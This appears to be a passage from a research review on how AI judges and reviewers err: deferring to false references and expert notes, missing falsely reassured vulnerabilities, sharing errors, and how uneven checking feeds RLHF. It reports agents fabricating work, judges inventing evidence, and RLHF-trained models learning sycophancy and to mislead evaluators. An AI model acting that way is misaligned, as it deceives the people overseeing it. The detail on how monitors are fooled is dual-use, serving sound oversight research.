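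A judge could score about 50% by accepting everything, rejecting everything or guessing. The paper's detailed results show which of these happened. The table below shows how often each judge accepted an answer to the science questions with false references. An ideal judge would have 100% in the first column of figures and 0% in the second.

| Judge | Accepted answers that matched the false reference | Accepted true answers that did not match it |
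|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking version | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o rejected about 86% of both kinds of answer, so it barely distinguished between them. It seems to have rejected one kind for being false and the other for not matching the reference.

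The thinking versions of the Qwen models, which reason before they answer, made the opposite mistake. They seldom rejected an answer that matched the reference, but they often accepted a familiar answer that did not. The contrast is clearest in the smaller Qwen model. Its accuracy was 54.7% in the ordinary version and 58.3% in the thinking version, with d′ of about 0.4 and 0.7. The threshold changed most. The ordinary version's errors were mostly false rejections of unfamiliar answers, while the thinking version's were mostly false acceptances of familiar ones. Accuracy alone does not reveal this change. GPT-5 made few errors, but most were also false acceptances of familiar answers.

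The judges did worse when the conflict was stronger. Plausible replacements lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions by 22 percentage points, and random ones lowered it by 49. Judges also lost more accuracy when the replacement was a famous person rather than an obscure one, and when the fact never changes. Lee and colleagues suggest that judges are less likely to set aside firmly held knowledge. An absurd reference might also look like a mistake in the answer key. Refusing to follow it could then be useful if the judge reported the problem instead of marking the answer wrong.

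Another version of the test used questions on which the judge's answer differed from the original reference. The researchers made the judge's answer the new reference, and the gap in grading accuracy between the two references almost disappeared. They conclude that the earlier failures came from a conflict with the judge's knowledge rather than from trouble following instructions. However, the original reference also conflicted with the judge's answer on these questions, and the judges graded about as well with it, so conflict alone is not enough to mislead a judge. Perhaps the judges' beliefs were weaker on these questions, or they recognised the correct answer when they saw it.

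Lee and colleagues also conclude that larger models are no less vulnerable, because the larger Qwen models sometimes lost more accuracy than the smaller ones. That is true of the versions that don't reason before judging, but among the thinking versions, the larger model lost 14 points on the science questions and the smaller one lost 40. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on each of the four sets. These results don't support the paper's description of the problem as a fundamental limitation of AI judges, since it was severe in older models that judged without reasoning but small in the strongest reasoning model tested.

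Telling an older model to reason step by step was not a reliable substitute. On the science questions, the instruction increased GPT-4o's accuracy loss from 49 points to 66 with random replacements, but reduced it from 22 points to 18 with plausible ones. The researchers read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. Telling the model to rely only on the reference worked better, reducing the loss with random replacements to 34 points.

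### Evidence that contradicts an earlier answer

A judge may also have to revise a verdict during a review, for example when a source contradicts an answer it has already accepted. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested how models revise their conclusions, using invented words so that knowledge from training could not help. For example, a model might be told that blickets usually float and that Toma is a blicket, then asked whether Toma floats. Later messages add facts that support the conclusion or defeat it, such as Toma being an exception.

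The researchers looked only at cases where a model had previously answered yes, and compared its accuracy after supporting facts with its accuracy after contradicting ones. On general rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 correctly revised its answer after just 3.5% of the contradicting facts, and its accuracy was 94 percentage points lower than after supporting facts. On problems about categories and subcategories, the gap was 25 points.

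The gap that Sadhu and colleagues call confirmation bias has simpler explanations. The right answer was still yes after a supporting fact, so a model that always answered yes, or always repeated its previous answer, would have a gap of 100 points without weighing any evidence. The order of the questions also mattered. One model had no gap when it was asked first whether the conclusion held and then whether the new fact had strengthened or weakened it, but it had a gap of 26 points when the order was reversed.

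Some models identified the contradiction but did not act on it. GPT-5-mini identified 95% of the contradicting facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the correct revised answer after only 20% of them. An AI judge could similarly write a sound objection and still pass the output, so people who read a judge's comments should check that its verdict follows from them.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

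In Sadhu and colleagues' experiment, extended reasoning cut Qwen3-32B's gap on the rules with exceptions from 67 points to 1. But GPT-5-mini, which is also a reasoning model, had a gap of 67 points on the same problems and almost none on the categories. The experiment included only these two reasoning setups, too few to show when reasoning reduces the gap.

A broader test found no clear benefit from reasoning. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 short business scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in a cue that should not affect the decision. Five of the scenarios tested confirmation bias, and the rest tested five other biases. Kraishan measured bias by how far the cue moved a model's choice along a scale of options. Reasoning models were no less biased overall than comparable models that did not reason, and bias did not reliably shrink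 with more reasoning.

On the confirmation items, all seven models moved in the opposite direction from the one expected in people, but five items are too few to establish this. The range of reasoning lengths was also narrow. Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used only about 117 at every setting above zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 at most. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how several thousand tokens of reasoning would affect these models. It does show that raising the limit doesn't guarantee longer reasoning.

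Longer reasoning can produce more wrong answers to factual questions. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models that had no access to sources. For most of them, more reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. When gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, used more than eight times as much reasoning on one set of questions, the share it answered wrongly rose by about 25 percentage points. Of the new wrong answers, 95% were to questions the model had declined to answer with less reasoning.

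The written reasoning suggests how this happened. In one case, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about when a researcher had received an honour went from "maybe in 2005", through made-up supporting details, to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this pattern consistent with confirmation bias. They also report that wrong answers first appeared about 17% of the way through the reasoning at the highest setting, compared with 46% at the lowest. That is weaker evidence, because the reasoning at the highest setting was eight times as long, so the wrong answers appeared after more text.

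Their paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect little benefit. A model that can't consult a source has only what it learned in training and what the question contains. If neither includes a particular date, reasoning for longer can't supply it. The same limit applies to an AI judge that has to decide from memory whether a date is right.

These results are easier to reconcile if reasoning mainly helps a judge use information it has. Lee and colleagues' judges had the reference answer, and Qwen3-32B had the rules and their exceptions, so careful reasoning could lead to the correct verdict. Zhao and colleagues' models often lacked the fact they needed. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit this explanation well, because it had all the information and interpreted it correctly but still gave the wrong answer.

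### Mistakes that the judge would also make

A judge may accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced 33% agreement.

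Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Some agreement is expected because some wrong options are more plausible than others. In other cases, the official answer may be wrong and both models right. Neither possibility makes agreement between two models more reliable evidence that an answer is correct.

Kim and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a judge model graded another model's answers against its own. The judge would accept wrong answers that matched its own and reject right answers to questions it had got wrong.

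Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 300 wrong, and the judge also gets 150 of those 300 wrong. If the two choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 150 questions, the judge accepts 90 of the model's errors and detects the other 210, or 70%. If they chose the same wrong answer only a third of the time, the judge would accept 50 errors and detect 83%. Suppose the judge also gets 50 of the other 700 questions wrong and so rejects 50 right answers. With 60% agreement, it accepts 740 answers, and the model appears to be 74% accurate when it is actually 70% accurate.

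Similarly, judges in Kim and colleagues' data overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. But these ratings were calculated from the models' answers, and a judge that reads another model's reasoning might notice a mistake it would otherwise have made.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models judge whether solutions were correct on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic and factual questions. Models that were better at solving the problems were generally also better at judging solutions. But they accepted a larger share of wrong solutions than weaker solvers did when the solutions were their own or came from related models. When the solutions came from unrelated models, they accepted a slightly smaller share.

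Lu and colleagues measured the practical benefit of a judge as the share of accepted solutions that were right minus the share of all solutions that were right. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the solutions that a judge accepts are right, the judge adds 15 percentage points. Models added the least when they judged their own solutions and the most when they judged solutions from unrelated models.

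One reason may be that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the solutions from one family of reasoning models and 73% of those from another. The model's own checking has already missed any errors left in a finished solution, so a second check by the same model may well miss them too. In that case the judge accepts its own mistakes because it can't detect them, not because it checks too little.

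Small judges also seem to lean towards acceptance. For the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models, 60% to 65% of the wrong verdicts were false acceptances. This share depends partly on how many of the answers were wrong, because more wrong answers give a judge more chances to accept one. The problem may be worse without a reference answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites work by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala showing that judges without one tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

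*Self-preference*, a tendency to rate one's own outputs above equally good ones, differs from failing to see one's own mistakes. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 100 everyday requests from 20 models. Two other AI judges scored the answers, and the researchers paired those with nearly equal scores. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and another model's twice, with the order swapped, and a choice counted only if the model made it both times. The researchers compared the result with how often the model picked a given answer when neither was its own.

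Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear preference. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%. More capable judges were not reliably more neutral. Making the judges compare the answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, instead of scoring each answer by itself, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

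These pairs contained answers of similar quality rather than a right and a wrong one, so they don't show how many errors a judge with a strong self-preference would pass. The pairing also depended on two AI judges, although it agreed with human groupings about 80% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult cases. Even so, the results contradict the common assumption that AI judges always favour their own answers.

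Using several AI judges should help if they make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 grading cases in which a judge called Jev was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the middle verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. A reviewer who investigated only when that verdict differed from Jev's would have missed nearly all of these errors. Some of them might instead be mistakes in the official grades, since grading is partly a matter of opinion.

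Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much information a panel of judges loses in this way. Among ten AI judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would be worth as much is

n / [1 + (n − 1)r],

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, it gives about 3.5. Increasing the panel to 100 judges with the same correlation would raise this only to 4.6, and no number of judges would take it above 4.8.

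Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies, so a panel of the best models may be less reliable than its size suggests. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis treated the judges' errors as independent.

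## How AI reviewers treat reassurances and alarms

AI judges often receive an opinion about the work along with the work, such as a warning from a code-checking tool or a comment from an earlier reviewer. A false reassurance about specific code can make a judge miss a real fault, while a false alarm about specific code often leads the judge to check that code and find nothing wrong. But when the opinion is only a verdict, with no details to check, false alarms can do more damage than false reassurances.

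### False notes about specific lines of code

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked AI judges whether functions from C and C++ programs contained a security vulnerability. They used 916 pairs, each consisting of a vulnerable function and its fixed version. The judges also received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. For each risky operation, such as reading from an array, the notes listed the checks protecting it and any missing protection.

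Liu and Gao then falsified some of the notes. On vulnerable functions, they replaced warnings about the missing check with a reassurance that the check was there. One false reassurance was that line 12 made sure a number was not negative, when line 12 only returned −1. On fixed functions, they added a false alarm that a check was missing or did not protect the operation. A judge could refute either kind of note by reading the function. They always compared the false notes with true notes about the same operations, so only their truth differed.

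DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the 83 vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they were falsely reassuring. With false reassurance, it missed ten functions that it had found with true notes and found one that it had missed. False alarms had the opposite of their intended effect, with the model correctly clearing 79% of fixed functions, compared with 67% with true notes.

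The study covered eleven configurations of models from four companies. False reassurances significantly lowered detection in five of them, by 11 to 19 percentage points, but false alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any. Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only about two points in the two configurations tested, which could be due to chance.

The judges' written answers suggest why. Deepseek-chat disputed the notes in 80% of its answers about false alarms but 28% of those about false reassurances, and nine of the eleven configurations showed the same pattern. Judges typically responded to an alarm by examining the operation, quoting the check that protected it and dismissing the note, but after a reassurance they more often repeated the note as fact and moved on to other code.

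Reassurances might be harder to refute, because showing that a check is absent can take more work than finding one that is present. To test this, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the notes again and asked it only to check each claim against the code. The table shows how many claims it refuted.

| Kind of claim | False claims refuted | True claims refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 76% | 2% |
| Alarm | 79% | 45% |

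The model refuted false reassurances and false alarms about equally often. But it also refuted nearly half of the true alarms, so it was much better at telling true reassurances from false ones (d′ of about 2.8) than at telling true alarms from false ones (about 0.9). During the audits, it therefore tended to leave reassurances unchecked even though it was better at checking them. Most functions had several false notes, however, and the model was somewhat less likely to refute all of them when they were reassurances (36 of 57 vulnerable functions) than when they were alarms (48 of 57 fixed functions).

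This pattern, which Liu and Gao call asymmetric scrutiny, depends on whether a note is reassuring or alarming, not on whether it surprises the judge. A reassurance would surprise a judge that already suspected a vulnerability. Liu and Gao examined whether models follow notes that fit their own leaning, but dropped the analysis because prompt changes unrelated to the notes' content altered verdicts about as often. Their results therefore don't show whether AI judges check surprising notes more closely than expected ones.

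### Measuring how far a note moves the verdict

Accuracy can hide the effect of a note. A judge that calls almost every function vulnerable will find most vulnerabilities whatever the notes contain, and a false alarm can hardly make it call more of them vulnerable. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes moved verdicts in the direction of the note:

reassurance shift = share of vulnerable functions judged safe with false reassurances − share judged safe with true notes

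alarm shift = share of fixed functions judged vulnerable with false alarms − share judged vulnerable with true notes

asymmetry = reassurance shift − alarm shift

The asymmetry is zero if judges follow false reassurances and false alarms equally, and positive if they follow false reassurances more. Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they tested it on seven new models. They fixed the hypothesis and the analysis before running those models, but published the plan only afterwards.

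Across the seven models, the reassurance shift averaged +0.11 and the alarm shift −0.06. The asymmetry averaged +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive for six models. The exception, kimi-k2.6, judged 79% of functions vulnerable even with true notes, and neither kind of false note shifted its judgments.

The measure uses only vulnerable functions for reassurances and only fixed functions for alarms, so it can't show whether a note changed how well a model distinguishes vulnerable code from fixed code or only how readily it calls code vulnerable. A model that reacted to false alarms by becoming less willing to call any code vulnerable would also have a negative alarm shift. This is less likely for deepseek-chat because it usually cleared the fixed functions by pointing to the check that was missing according to the alarm, and because true notes about the relevant operations,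 including true alarms, did not lower its detection of real vulnerabilities.

### Instructions and separate checks

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The most promising change to the audit prompt was to relabel each reassurance as something "to verify". This raised deepseek-chat's detection under false reassurances from 64% to 82% on the functions used to choose the change, but only from 38% to 45% on 192 new pairs, a difference that could easily be chance. Liu and Gao conclude that they overestimated the effect because they picked the best of four strategies on the same functions they used to measure it.

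Other simple changes also failed. Printing the cited line of code beside the note made no difference, even when that line plainly contradicted the note. Removing all reassurances did not improve detection where they had been false, and lowered it by 10 points where they had been true.

A separate checking step worked better. Before the audit, the model checked each claim against the code and marked it as confirmed, refuted or unclear. The audit prompt then listed the refuted claims under an instruction not to rely on them. In a preplanned test on 300 unseen pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false reassurances from 54% to 66% without changing its accuracy when the notes were true. For Alibaba's qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84% under false reassurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, but neither change was statistically significant.

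On those 300 pairs, false reassurances had lowered deepseek-chat's score by only about 6 points, half of what the separate check added, so the check probably did more than cancel the false notes. When the check refutes a reassurance, the judge learns exactly which protection is missing, and in this experiment the missing protection was the vulnerability. The benefit is likely to be smaller where the analyser has overlooked a vulnerability without offering any reassurance about it.

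How the judge learned the result also seemed to matter. In development tests, listing the refuted claims raised detection by 13 points, while deleting them without comment raised it by 6. Asking the model for a verdict before it saw the notes gave little protection against false reassurances, although it made true notes slightly more useful. The separate check doubles the number of model calls. Liu and Gao ran all these tests on functions read in isolation, mostly with models that did not reason at length before answering.

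### A false verdict from a supposed expert

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), by Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, reports very different results. Its judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, and could inspect files, query databases, run code or search the web to find out. Each judge first assessed an agent's work three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. It then assessed the same work three more times with a note attributing the opposite verdict to a domain expert. According to the note, the expert had reviewed the work and was confident that it met all the requirements, or that it left some unmet.

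The table combines results from about 980 pieces of work in five datasets. The last column shows what would happen if every note were wrong.

| Judge | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy if all notes are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% | 72.1% | 54.9% |
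| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% | 70.5% | 50.5% |

With the five datasets weighted equally, notes overturned an average of 40% of Opus's right verdicts, the highest average among the four judges. Individual results ranged from 3% for Sonnet on software fixes to 77% for Qwen on database tasks, where only 47 of its verdicts were right to begin with.

All four judges changed their verdicts more often when the note was right than when it was wrong. By this measure, Opus and Sonnet were about equally good at telling right notes from wrong ones (d′ of about 0.7 and 0.8), but Opus had a much lower threshold for changing its verdict. These figures may overstate the judges' ability, since their wrong verdicts were probably less certain and more likely to change on a second attempt even without a note.

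On four of the five datasets, a note that the work had failed did more damage than a note that it had succeeded.

| Type of task | Successful work: right verdicts overturned by a note of failure | Failed work: right verdicts overturned by a note of success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command line | 28% | 5% |
| Software fixes | 21% | 36% |

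Too little checking was not the main cause. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Sonnet confirmed that all 200 were there and that the work met the requirements, but still failed it, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

Brown and colleagues used three language models to classify cases like this by comparing each judge's work with and without the note. Opus had reached the right conclusion and then reversed it in 75% of the cases where a note misled it, and Sonnet in 67%. Three people also classified 97 cases from all four judges without seeing the models' labels. They labeled 73% as reversals of this kind and attributed 18% to a shallower investigation and 9% to invented evidence. The two smaller judges more often stopped early or invented support for the note.

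Opus and Sonnet were also more likely to abandon a correct verdict when they investigated for longer. The correlations were weak (0.21 and 0.23), and the other two judges showed the opposite pattern. Brown and colleagues did not control how long a judge worked, so investigating longer may not have caused the reversals. Ambiguous work, for example, may both take longer to investigate and make a different verdict easier to justify. Still, the results give no reason to think that telling Opus and Sonnet to investigate more would protect them from a false note.

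In some cases a false reassurance did cut the investigation short, much as Liu and Gao describe. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of 300,024 employees but made up a table of 12 and analysed that. Without a note, the judge counted the real records, found the problem and rated the work 25% complete. When given a note that the work was complete, the judge saw that the data looked like a sample but never opened the real tables, and rated the work 95% complete.

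### Claims a judge can check and verdicts it can't

The studies' results probably differ because their notes took different amounts of work to refute. Each of Liu and Gao's alarms concerned one operation, so a judge could dismiss it by finding the check that protected that operation. Brown and colleagues' note of failure did not identify which requirements the agent had missed, so a judge would have to confirm that the agent met every requirement and be sure that its own understanding of each one matched the expert's. A note that the work met every requirement is easier to refute, because a judge needs to find only one clear failure.

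A vague alarm can also lead a judge to interpret the same evidence differently. One agent had to identify five instruments in a museum's collection, and called one a huqin when the museum listed it as an erhu. With or without the note of failure, the judge looked up the same article and learned that the erhu belongs to the huqin family. It usually considered the answer close enough to pass when there was no note, but failed the work for misidentifying an instrument when there was one.

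This explanation may also fit software fixes, the one dataset where notes of failure did less damage. Brown and colleagues suggest that passing tests made it harder to persuade a judge that good work had failed, since a judge can check a vague alarm against a test in one step. They also suspect the judges may have seen this well-known dataset in training. The two explanations have not been tested separately.

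*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) partly tests the effect of bare verdicts. The study used 435 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions from the same collection as Liu and Gao, but its notes stated only that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". Labelling the code "VULNERABLE" instead of "SAFE" raised the share of vulnerabilities that Claude Sonnet 4.6 found by 28 percentage points, and the share of fixed functions it wrongly flagged by 32 points. Six of the eight models shifted toward the label, while GPT-5.2 and Mistral Small 3 shifted away from it.

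Bare alarms therefore seem able to cause false rejections on the kind of code where specific alarms did not. The comparison is rough, because the two studies mostly used different models and part of each gap comes from the "SAFE" label. Shahriar and colleagues also limited explanations to ten words, which left little room for checking. A direct test would give the same judge the same code twice, once with a false alarm that names the unprotected operation and once with a false alarm that does not.

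### How much the source matters

Authority affects how strongly judges respond to a note. In a separate experiment, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet failed work, a list of possible error types, and a note stating that the work contained all of them. When the note came from a domain expert, Sonnet marked 80% of the types it had previously left unmarked. This fell to 62% for a note with no source, 54% for an automated checker and 38% for another AI judge. Confident wording also mattered, with "definitely" producing an effect of 62%, compared with 22% for "possibly". Asking Sonnet to check for the errors, without stating that they were there, also had an effect of about 22%.

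The supposed expert's authority may therefore explain part of the damage in the main experiment, but even a weak source had some influence. A first-person note from someone who admitted they had "only skimmed" the work overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the expert's note. Some of the 11% may be ordinary variation between runs, since taking the majority verdict from three runs reduces that variation but does not remove it.

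A record can also reassure a judge just by being incomplete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), Shah, Kakade and Patel asked judges whether answers cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, and sometimes a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half of the record's entries, so it listed some replaced standards as still in force. This affected 24 answers.

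| Judge | Errors caught from the documents alone | Errors caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Relying on the record was partly reasonable, because the researchers had removed any sentence in the documents that stated the replacement. When they presented the record as an unverified note from an automated system, all the judges except Gemma again caught most of the errors they had stopped catching, but they also went back to rejecting some correct answers. The accurate wording "no replacement recorded" did not help, so a record with no false statements can still mislead a judge who treats its gaps as reassurance.

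The authority of a note's source does not explain why alarms did more damage than reassurances in one study and less in the other. Alarms and reassurances came from the same analyser in Liu and Gao's study, and from the same kind of expert in Brown and colleagues' study. A more trusted source should strengthen both kinds of note.

### Changes in threshold without better judgement

A note can increase the number of errors a judge catches without improving its judgement. Shahriar and colleagues varied the earlier verdict, the apparent author of the code and the wording of the task. Across all 48 combinations of model and cue, detection and false rejections rose or fell by almost the same number of percentage points (correlation 0.965). The cues made the models more or less willing to call code vulnerable, but no better at telling vulnerable code from fixed code.

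When GPT-5.2 reviewed code attributed to a senior security engineer, it flagged nine vulnerable functions that it passed without that attribution. It correctly explained the vulnerability in only two of them and part of the problem in two more. The other five count as detections even though its explanation of the fault was clearly wrong.

These models could barely tell vulnerable functions from safe ones to begin with. Half of the functions were vulnerable, and so were only about half of the ones the models flagged, which is close to what random flagging would produce. If a judge can barely tell two groups apart, changing its threshold will affect both about equally. The experiment therefore shows that cues didn't make weak judges good at the task, but it doesn't show how cues would affect a judge that was already good at it.

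The best remedy that Brown and colleagues tested also worked mainly by changing the threshold. They added a line to Sonnet's instructions warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable and telling it to rely on the evidence. The share of right verdicts that notes overturned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that they corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. Sonnet's ability to tell right notes from wrong ones, measured by d′, hardly changed, going from about 0.4 to 0.5. The instruction is worthwhile if most notes that contradict the judge are wrong, but less so if they come from careful reviewers. The researchers also wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other cues.

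### Whether lenient judges are easier to reassure

A judge's starting leniency limits how far a note can move it, as happened with kimi-k2.6. Starting leniency might also explain the direction of the effect, if judges that already lean towards acceptance are easier to make more lenient than to make strict.

In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) propose this explanation for an effect of the examples in a judge's prompt. They had a small 2024 model, Llama-3.1-8B, decide whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers, and varied how many of the prompt's four worked examples ended in acceptance. People had judged the same answers, 200 from each of two datasets.

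| Examples in the prompt | Answers accepted, first dataset | Answers accepted, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted, three rejected | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two accepted, two rejected (two sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three accepted, one rejected | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human judgement | 56.5% | 63.5% |

The judge became far more lenient when most of its examples were accepted answers, but it did not become strict when most were rejected. In the first dataset, the judge with mostly rejected examples turned down 54 of the 87 answers that people had rejected and 30 of the 113 they had accepted. With mostly accepted examples, it turned down 21 of the 87 and 7 of the 113. The d′ was about 0.9 with mostly rejected examples and 0.8 with mostly accepted ones, so nearly all of the change was in the judge's threshold for rejecting an answer.

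Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards acceptance, so rejected examples had to overcome that tendency to have any effect. They did not measure the tendency, and their results show little sign of it, since the judge accepted about as many answers as people did when given balanced examples. They also used only one set of examples for each direction, and the mostly accepted set had a different mix of question types.

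The model's initial leniency explains Liu and Gao's results even less well. With true notes, deepseek-chat cleared 67% of the fixed functions, so false alarms could have turned many right verdicts into wrong ones. With false alarms, it reversed none of those verdicts and correctly cleared eight more functions.

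## What models learn from uneven checking

Developers train AI models on reviewers' verdicts, so a reviewer who seldom checks expected answers can reward a wrong answer that looks normal more than a right one that looks odd. Experiments show that models learn some reviewer errors and repeat them on new questions. None of the experiments below follows the whole process from uneven checking to the trained model's behaviour.

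### How verdicts become a reward

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several answers to a question, and a reviewer accepts or rejects each one. An acceptance counts as a reward of 1 and a rejection as 0. The training program then adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

People can't judge every answer that training produces, so developers often collect a sample of human ratings and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters are biased, the reward model can learn their bias.

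Suppose a reviewer checks 10% of expected answers and 90% of surprising ones, and accepts whatever they don't check. A check catches 90% of wrong answers but also wrongly rejects 20% of right ones. The chance of acceptance is then

1 − share checked × share of checked answers rejected.

A wrong but expected answer has a 91% chance of passing review (1 − 0.10 × 0.90), while a right but surprising answer has an 82% chance (1 − 0.90 × 0.20).

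| | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 98% | 91% | 7 points |
| Surprising | 82% | 19% | 63 points |

When the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is surprising, the wrong answer receives a higher average reward (0.91 vs. 0.82), so training makes the wrong answer more likely. If the reviewer's expectations are right on 90% of questions, a model that always gives the expected answer receives an average reward of 0.973, while a model that is always right receives 0.964.

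This result depends on false rejections. If checks never rejected right answers, the right surprising answer would always earn 1. At these checking rates, the wrong answer earns more only if checks reject over 10% of right surprising answers. The wrong answer also loses its advantage if the reviewer checks more than 20% of expected answers.

Even without that reversal, uneven checking weakens the signal from which the model learns about accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains that when errors are random, this signal shrinks in proportion to the gap in the last column of the table. Here it is nine times weaker for expected answers than for surprising ones.

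A 9-point advantage for the wrong answer may look small, but training can magnify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealised form of training in which

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward),

where β is how strongly training pursues the reward. Suppose a model gives the wrong expected answer 40% of the time before training and the right surprising answer otherwise. The wrong answer's share rises to 62% if β is 10 and to 98% if β is 50. Training has less to amplify when the wrong answer is rare. With β at 10, an answer that started at 1% would reach only 2.4%.

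### Do raters reward agreement?

Much of the evidence on biased ratings concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had a language model label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, then tested which features predicted the answer people preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

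Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, on 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also chose the true answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, though they could not check anything online.

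Using this reward model had mixed effects. Reinforcement learning made models more likely to repeat a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong poet, but using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers made them less likely to do so. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be its only source.

A newer analysis from Meta suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often justified. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human ratings and separated users' valid claims from their mistaken ones. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Most often, the two answers were equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was frequently strongest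 where the user was right.

When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters from five countries to study differences in values. The bias therefore depends on who rates and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even justified agreement could cause problems, because a model trained mostly on users who are right may learn that agreeing is rewarded in general.

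Neither analysis measured how closely raters checked the answers. Raters may have let agreeable errors through because they checked them less, or they may have checked everything equally and liked agreement. The user's view may also differ from what the rater already believed.

### When approval rises but accuracy doesn't

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared human approval of model answers with their correctness, before and after RLHF training. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points across three setups but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong story answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For wrong programs, it rose by 18 points.

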